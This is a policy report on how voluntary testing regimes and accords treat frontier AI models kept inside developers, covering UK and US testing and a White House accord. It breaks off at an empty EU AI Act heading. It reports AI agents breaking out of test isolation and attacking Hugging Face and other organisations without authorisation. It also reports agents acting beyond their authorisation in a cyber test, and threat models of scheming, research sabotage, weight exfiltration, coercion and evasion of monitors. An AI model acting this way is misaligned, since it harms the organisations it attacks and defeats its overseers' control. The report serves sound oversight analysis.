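# How pre-deployment testing and the EU AI Act treat AI models used only inside the companies that build them

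## What internal deployment is and why testing is usually tied to release

Internal deployment means using an AI model only inside the company that developed it. Staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to write code and run experiments, sometimes months before customers can use them, and some of these models never reach customers. The models that matter most here are frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Governments and outside experts test such models, and several laws now regulate them, but most of these tests and laws are tied to release, when a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company. A developer can therefore use an internal-only model, meaning one it has not released, for a great deal of work before any outsider examines it.

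Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment. In most programmes, "deployment" means release, although internal use is also a kind of deployment. The trigger for a test or legal duty is the event or threshold that makes it apply.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers train the model and test it in an isolated environment, where they measure its capabilities and look for problems such as bypassing security restrictions. If the model passes a safety review, staff begin to use it for ordinary work, for example in the staff version of ChatGPT, and the company monitors how it behaves there before deciding whether to release it. By this point the model can access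 the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, according to a summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk.

Release can also happen in stages. In a partner-only release, the developer gives the model only to selected organisations. OpenAI does something similar with its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences, which offer strong capabilities only to experts and researchers it has vetted. A public release opens the model to everyone else.

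A company can stop at any of these steps. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, predicts that developers will use a growing number of their best systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use. It gives two commercial reasons. A company that can automate its own researchers' work may earn more from that than from selling licences, and keeping its best model off the market denies rivals both the model and the knowledge of what it can do.

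In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, as the newsletter The Rundown AI noted in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so the public got the proofs without getting access to the model. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release also carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available, for access or use, "exclusively for the developing organization". An AI system here means a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but excludes systems still under development, counting only those that perform tasks and produce value for the company. This line is hard to draw in practice,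 because a team that lets a model design and run its experiments is developing AI and using it at the same time.

### How internal use differs from customer use

Customers usually get a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests and fitted with filters. Researchers inside the company often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research and safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable. Stix and colleagues add that companies face less commercial pressure to make a model safe when no customer will see it fail.

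Access also differs. Customers reach the model through an interface that the company meters and logs, while an employee with the right permissions may be able to connect the model to other tools or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The model may also have permission to read the company's code, write new code and start training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast a chatbot sold to customers, which cannot alter the company's production systems, with an internal research system that might be able to.

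Companies also use their models for automated AI research, in which the models help design, train and test new models. A flaw in one model can therefore affect its successors, including those later released to the public. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the flaw, because the company is usually the only source of information about an internal model. With a released model, they can also learn from user complaints, press coverage and independent studies.

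In April 2025 much of this was informed guesswork. Stix and colleagues said they had no public evidence about the permissions that companies gave internal systems. OpenAI's November 2026 account supports them on access, at least for one company, but is more mixed on safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI applies the same classifiers (automated filters) against cyberattacks and bioweapons to staff use as to public use, and monitors all staff use of frontier models. But OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face break-in, which began in internal evaluations. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models in those evaluations ran "with reduced safeguards" so that testers could see the full extent of the models' cyber skills. OpenAI therefore seems to use weaker safeguards mainly in research and testing, and less in everyday staff use.

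### How much work the models do internally

The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since tried to estimate how far ahead internal models are of public ones. What models do during this gap matters as well as its length, and they now do far more than GPT-4 could.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had contributed less total effort than the humans. The agents still needed human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

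The second set came on 18 November, in a sequel also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It includes OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a delegated research task with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, as The Rundown AI points out, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, which shows how heavily the staff rely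 on agents but is weak evidence of the quality of the results.

Anthropic used a different measure and found a similar pattern. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Neither company has fully automated its research, but both now depend on models for a substantial part of it, and tests done at release come too late to cover that work.

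### Why product-safety rules test at market entry

A car maker crash-tests a new car, a toy maker checks for parts that could choke a child, and the maker of a medical device runs clinical trials. In each case the main risk falls on the people who buy or use the product, and there are none before it is sold. Market entry is also a convenient point for regulators because they can see it happen and the product is finished by then, so the results of testing one car apply to the thousands built after it.

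Kwon and Casper trace the treatment of internal AI systems to this tradition. They argue that AI rules inherited the assumptions that development ends before use begins, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties start at market entry. Some other industries are regulated differently. US drug companies must submit their trial protocols before and during testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

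AI companies largely followed the product model in their own policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needed sufficient safeguards before OpenAI would deploy it. OpenAI required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only for models that reached the higher "Critical" threshold. This exception mattered in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

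### METR's argument against relying on release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against tying testing to release. It wrote that this approach makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, but that a company can also put people who aren't its customers at risk just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally.

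A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the risk that they will misuse it, but the risk of theft begins with training and lasts as long as the company keeps the weights, whether or not it releases the model. Earlier testing would help the company judge how much security the model needs, though it would not stop a thief. METR's main remedy for theft is to secure the weights before developing anything more powerful.

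An employee might use a model to cause harm for ideological or practical reasons, and testing after staff have started using the model cannot prevent that. METR also worried more broadly that a handful of people could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system.

The last of METR's three threats is loss of control. An AI agent may pursue goals that nobody intended. Inside a company, it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before staff begin using the model. This was the most speculative of the three threats in January 2025, but it became much less speculative after the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

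METR considered testing before release probably necessary but certainly not sufficient. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to tell the public more about how they manage unreleased models. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this position. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

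### Two scenarios from Apollo Research

Stix and colleagues looked further ahead, to systems more capable than those of 2025. They deliberately covered only two scenarios and left out theft and most forms of misuse.

They first consider loss of control through automated AI research, in which a company uses a model to help build its successor, the successor does the job better, and the cycle repeats. One risk is that progress could become too fast for the company or any government to prepare for. Because this progress would happen internally, outsiders could no longer extrapolate from the models on the market. The other risk is that the model doing the research might be "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Such a model could gather computing power and permissions, or tamper with safety research, while appearing to do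 its job. When they wrote, researchers had already seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments. Whether a model could keep it up for months inside a company was a matter of judgement, and largely still is.

The other scenario could happen even if the model is obedient. A company whose research speeds up in this way could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. In its own summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research describes the extreme case, in which a small group or a single person uses the company's internal systems to stage a coup.

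Both scenarios require extensive automation of research. An agent that finishes about half of its short research tasks alone cannot sustain a research programme by itself, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so it is difficult to dismiss the scenarios as remote.

### The case for leaving tests at release

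Internal users are few, and their employer knows who they are. It controls the computers on which the model runs, and it can discipline or dismiss anyone who abuses the model. Kwon and Casper, who favour closer attention to internal use, acknowledge that this is why companies can accept weaker safeguards there. On release, the number and variety of users and tasks increase sharply, and the developer has to defend against people who set out to make the model do harm. Strangers seeking help with cyberattacks are mostly a problem for released models, and METR agrees that tests before release can prevent many such harms. Staff use also lets a company see how the model behaves in real work before outsiders depend on it. Rules that made internal use as burdensome as release would weaken the incentive to hold a model back for this kind of trial.

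This is a good argument about misuse by outsiders and a fair one about misuse by ordinary employees. It is weaker where the few known users are the company's own leaders, as in the second of Apollo's scenarios, and it does not address theft. It is weakest on loss of control, because many of the "users" inside a company are now AI agents directed by other agents. Research can also involve larger set-ups than public use does. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious employee behind them, and OpenAI says nobody had told them to target the company.

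## The UK AI Security Institute's voluntary testing

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has "no legal power to compel companies to share models" (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it relies on companies to share them voluntarily. In practice, companies offer a model when they are preparing to release it. A company that plans to keep a model for its own staff has no release to prepare for, and nothing obliges it to tell the institute that the model exists.

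### What companies agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul

The arrangement goes back to two international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, AI developers voluntarily agreed to pre-deployment safety testing, according to Computer Weekly. At Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. The Seoul commitments therefore apply before release, but they mainly concern the companies' own assessments. They give no government a right to test models, and they leave each company to explain what role, if any, outsiders play.

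The Seoul text does not define "deploying", so the word could include internal use. The institute uses the word more narrowly, to mean release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its October 2024 description of its methods, contrasts pre-deployment testing with later testing of how a model performs "in the wild". It uses the phrase "will be deployed" only for the version with its safety training in place, which is the version customers get.

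The institute also has arrangements with individual companies. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. These arrangements have not guaranteed access to models. Before the 2024 general election, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were worried by press reports that the institute could not get some of the models promised at Bletchley.

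### How a test runs

The institute first chooses which models it wants to test. In its first year, it looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging this roughly by the computing power used in training. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. After choosing a model, it needs the developer to offer access.

The institute's testers ask for both the version the developer plans to release and a helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests. They ask to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Without this access, they might mistake a model with strong safeguards for an incapable one. They also want regular discussions with the company's engineers and the results of the company's own tests. The institute presents all this as what good testing requires, but each company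 decides how much of it to grant.

The institute may test a version that differs slightly from the one customers receive. In November 2025 it published results from testing a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It has also considered testing mostly "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the eventual release, but it had not decided how similar a proxy must be.

Time is short when a release date is close. The institute's 2024 plan had three tiers, with worrying results in one leading to the next:

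| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out capabilities, new attacks on safeguards, some testing by outside experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

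The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards. To save time, its staff design the experiments and draft the report's format before the model arrives.

After testing a model, the institute gives its findings to the developer, ideally before release. The developer can then strengthen a safeguard, delay the launch or release the model unchanged, even if the institute disagrees about a serious risk. The institute does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young to support such assurance. Its findings do have practical effects, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

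### What the public record contains

By October 2024 the institute had published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. Over the next two months it reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested jointly with its US counterpart. It has since reported on many more models. The government does not disclose every test, so the published reports give only a minimum count of the models tested.

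In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, declined to say in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He replied on 14 January that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it has access to.

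Six months later he was more forthcoming, telling MPs on 8 July that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The list omits xAI and Meta, though this does not show that either company had refused. His statement also gives little information about internal-only models. A company could fit his description by submitting every flagship product before launch, while its researchers used a stronger model that the institute had never seen.

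### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the institute did not get to test an Anthropic model before its release to outside organisations. Anthropic launched the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, and only for partners in its Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute but had given similar US bodies access. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had received an earlier Mythos model in April, before the public could use any model of that class, so it had reason to expect access to this one.

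Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a reason when IT Pro reported the story. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson played the matter down, saying that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week.

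On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

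If the official was right about "every new frontier model", the policy might also explain Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed the connection. The policy would also have to fit with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Perhaps US testers finished with Astra in time for the British to test it too. The order of testing matters because once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could still study it but could no longer give Anthropic findings to act on before launch.

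On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that US developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode still showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's access simply by asking, despite the institute's good relations with the companies. The existence of these models was about to become public. If they had been for internal use only, the institute might not have known that it was missing anything.

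### What the institute has done on internal use

Every pre-deployment test uses a model that is still unreleased, as the Opus 4.5 snapshot was. The helpful-only versions that the institute asks for also resemble those that company researchers use. The institute can therefore already test the kind of model that stays inside a company, but it has no agreed occasion for doing so when no release is planned.

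Some of the institute's research examines conditions inside AI companies. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which models now do for their developers. In July 2026 it reported on attempts to defeat the internal systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor AI agents for bad behaviour. Earlier work examined whether monitors could catch sabotage by coding agents. In October 2026 it proposed technical best practice for frontier AI development and said it would develop the proposals with industry. Companies have therefore let the institute examine parts of their internal safeguards, though again only voluntarily and on subjects they agreed to.

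In October 2024, the institute suggested an alternative to release-based testing. Models would be tested at intervals throughout their lives, for example when a model passed the previous best on general benchmarks during training, or when a developer connected it to new tools. A model used only inside the company could meet either trigger. The institute called interval testing a "more sophisticated approach" than its practice at the time.

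Testing internal models does pose some technical difficulties. A tester who receives only the model cannot reproduce the source code, credentials and other agents that the model can reach inside the company. According to eWeek, any future law would face the same problem, because it would have to specify whether testers examine the base model or the whole agent with its tools and permissions. Internal models also change often, so a test lasting several weeks might describe a version that staff have already stopped using. These difficulties are reasons for outside testers to work inside the company or to test more often, but they do not explain why the present agreements stop at release.

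### The case for keeping access voluntary

The institute had begun voluntary pre-deployment tests by February 2024, only three months after it was founded. It could change its methods as the models changed without waiting for new legislation, whereas a statute that listed particular tests would soon be out of date.

A better argument for voluntary testing is that it gives the institute deeper access. The institute's most useful requests are for models without safeguards, the results of internal tests and frank conversations with the engineers who know a model best. Parliament could order a company to hand over a model, but making its engineers helpful would be much harder. Companies also trust the institute with commercial secrets. It is a research body with no power to punish them, and it protects those secrets with code names and need-to-know access. The same companies might tell a regulator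 only what the law required.

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds made a different argument when he rejected calls for a testing law on 6 December 2026, as reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He said frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to constrain it, and Britain could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself. This is a serious concern about conditions on sale, because a developer can avoid them by launching elsewhere. But without a law, British customers would depend on models whose testing their government cannot guarantee, and the events of September showed how quickly that testing can stop.

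### The case for a statute

The debate grew sharper in August 2026, after the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute concluded from the incident that harm may arise when capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" go beyond what they are authorised to do (quoted in Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The incident suggested that release is a poor marker of when danger begins. It also showed that testers can cause accidents themselves, a risk that any law giving them more models to test would have to address.

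In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in. Narayan had already declined in July to rule out legislation. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told another committee chair only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

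The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for a law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. They identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and insufficient control over internal deployment, training and containment. The committee was right to list these two separately, because a law could give the institute access to every model before release and still not cover models used only internally. Among other measures, the MPs suggested that Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could apply whether or not a model is released.

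The government has moved closer to the committee's view of the problem than to its proposed solution. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might be approaching the point of improving itself without human direction. He quoted a letter in which the institute's directors wrote that companies were "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. This concern applies to internal use, whether or not a model is released. Burnham proposed that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Embedded experts could observe models that customers never use. But Burnham offered this as a principle for international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and asked companies to cooperate in the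 meantime (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

On 5 December, the day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. Her proposal would make testing a normal part of development, but as Business Quarter describes it, the deadline is still commercial release, so a company that never sold a model would never reach that deadline.

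A British law triggered by internal use would be hard to apply to foreign developers. Britain can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but a developer that uses a model only in its California offices needs no British permission. Google DeepMind is an exception, because it has its headquarters in London and its staff there use its models. Parliament could try to regulate the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, or make disclosure of their internal models a condition of selling the released ones in Britain. The second option would reach further, but it would carry the risk Reynolds described, that the companies would rather withhold their products.

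## US government testing agreements and the White House accord

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government, unlike Britain's, could regulate what they do internally. So far the executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. A Commerce Department centre tests models under agreements with five companies, and a presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models for cyber testing. Both arrangements focus on the release of models. In September 2026 six companies also signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to some models before anyone plans to release them.

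### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The parties have since renegotiated those earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

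The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before they are "publicly available", assess them again after release and do related research. CAISI tests for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which the UK institute also asks for. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret knowledge that a company's own testers lack. CAISI's findings may lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", but NIST mentions no power to delay a launch.

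"Publicly available" sets a latest point for a first test but no earliest one, so CAISI could examine a model that is still in training or that only the developer's staff use. However, NIST does not say that a developer must offer a model for testing at either stage. It also describes CAISI as the industry's contact for testing "commercial AI systems". A research model that a company never intends to sell fits that description poorly, even if the company profits from using it.

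By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". So US government testers, like their British counterparts, can get access to frontier models that the public cannot use.

The phrase shows much less about internal-only models in general, because NIST does not name the unreleased models or explain why they were unreleased. Some may have been weeks from launch, and others may have been in use by selected partners, as Anthropic's first Mythos model was that spring. Developers may have shelved the rest or kept them for staff. As with the UK institute's tests, the total also does not show how many models the testers did not see.

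### The June 2026 order on cyber testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another route for testing, aimed at models with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm A&O Shearman links the policy change to Anthropic's release of Mythos in April and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which highlighted the risk that such systems pose to critical infrastructure. The central part of the order is titled "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

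The order directed officials to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, decides which models meet the threshold.

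Officials also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. A developer may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that this access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government may choose the trusted partners together.

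An internal-only model could meet the threshold, because the threshold depends on what a model can do. The consultation is open to models under development, so it could also take place before a developer has decided on release. However, the access period is counted back from a release. A release to partners alone qualifies, which is an improvement on programmes tied to a public launch, but a model that never leaves the company has no release date to count from. Even for a released model, 30 days may cover only the end of its internal use, which lasted six months for GPT-4.

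Developers can decline every step. Taft reports that the order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The government therefore cannot use the order to make companies wait for permission to launch a model, or to demand a model that a company wants to keep to itself.

The finished framework may go further than the order, but the administration had not published it by early September. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release it. The signatories included both the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies and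 leave Congress to legislate without seeing it.

In early August, officials reportedly told companies that the framework would not apply to US open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Within days, the White House was preparing to include such models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The dispute was about which kinds of release to cover, and nothing in the reporting suggests that officials were also considering models with no release at all.

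### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft, one of the five companies with CAISI agreements, did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but have no CAISI agreements.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The first layer is internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. These controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls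 work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls apply during training, so they cover a model however the company plans to use it. Whether they still apply after training depends on the meaning of "deployment", which the accord appears to leave undefined. If deployment includes internal use, the controls apply for as long as anyone uses the model. If it means release, as it does in most testing programmes, a company could argue that a finished model its staff use every day is neither in training nor deployed.

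The wider reading fits the accord's purpose better. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the wording on hacking to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures during testing. A commitment that applied only to released products would not have addressed testing, where these incidents happened.

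The accord set no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, takes xAI's place among the six companies.

| Commitment | Deadline | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes during training; afterwards it depends on the meaning of "deployment" |
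| Internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Yes, wherever the controls apply |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit | Yes, wherever the controls apply |
| Independent board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Yes, through the reports it receives |

None of these commitments depends on a model being released. The external auditor could be especially useful, because an outsider would have a reason to ask how the company controls models that customers never see. But an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its agents properly without measuring how dangerous the underlying model is, which is CAISI's job. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

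Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's board committee. The published commitments do not require the company to share those findings with the government or the public, or to tell either that a particular internal model exists. A company could therefore keep every commitment without CAISI knowing about its strongest model.

The White House also announced no means of enforcement, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that outsiders can do this when companies cooperate. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between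 developers would reduce the risks.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the signatory Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. If Congress enacted them in the same words, the law would apply before a model's release, but Congress would still need to define "deployment" and decide who sees the audits.

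### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Events in the first week of December showed how the US government learns about internal models in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot simply remove them. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

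By then the US government already knew. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The mixed messages confused even security experts, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. Separate Anthropic research on post-quantum cryptography, published two days earlier and also done with unreleased models, added to the confusion.

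Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot judge how long they waited.

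The companies cite no legal duty to report, and none of the federal arrangements seems to have imposed one. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support information-sharing, but it does not describe a requirement to report discoveries. The June order invites developers to provide access to models, which is different from telling officials what a model has found. Under the accord, reports go to the board. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the AI task force, nevertheless said that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He was describing a general promise of good behaviour, and a company could keep a similar discovery to itself without clearly breaking any of the accord's specific commitments.

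Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to come forward anyway. Security researchers commonly warn the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it, and changing cryptographic standards requires government coordination. Both companies also depend on the affected cryptography and now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. These incentives worked well here, but they would be weaker if a discovery embarrassed the company that made it or gave it an advantage over its rivals.

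Other governments depended on what the US government chose to share. The companies name only the US government in their account of whom they told, and they consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. There is no public sign that the UK AI Security Institute learned of the weaknesses by testing the models. Governments that were not briefed had only the NSA's public warning of 2 December, which did not identify the algorithms at risk.

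## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model used only internally?

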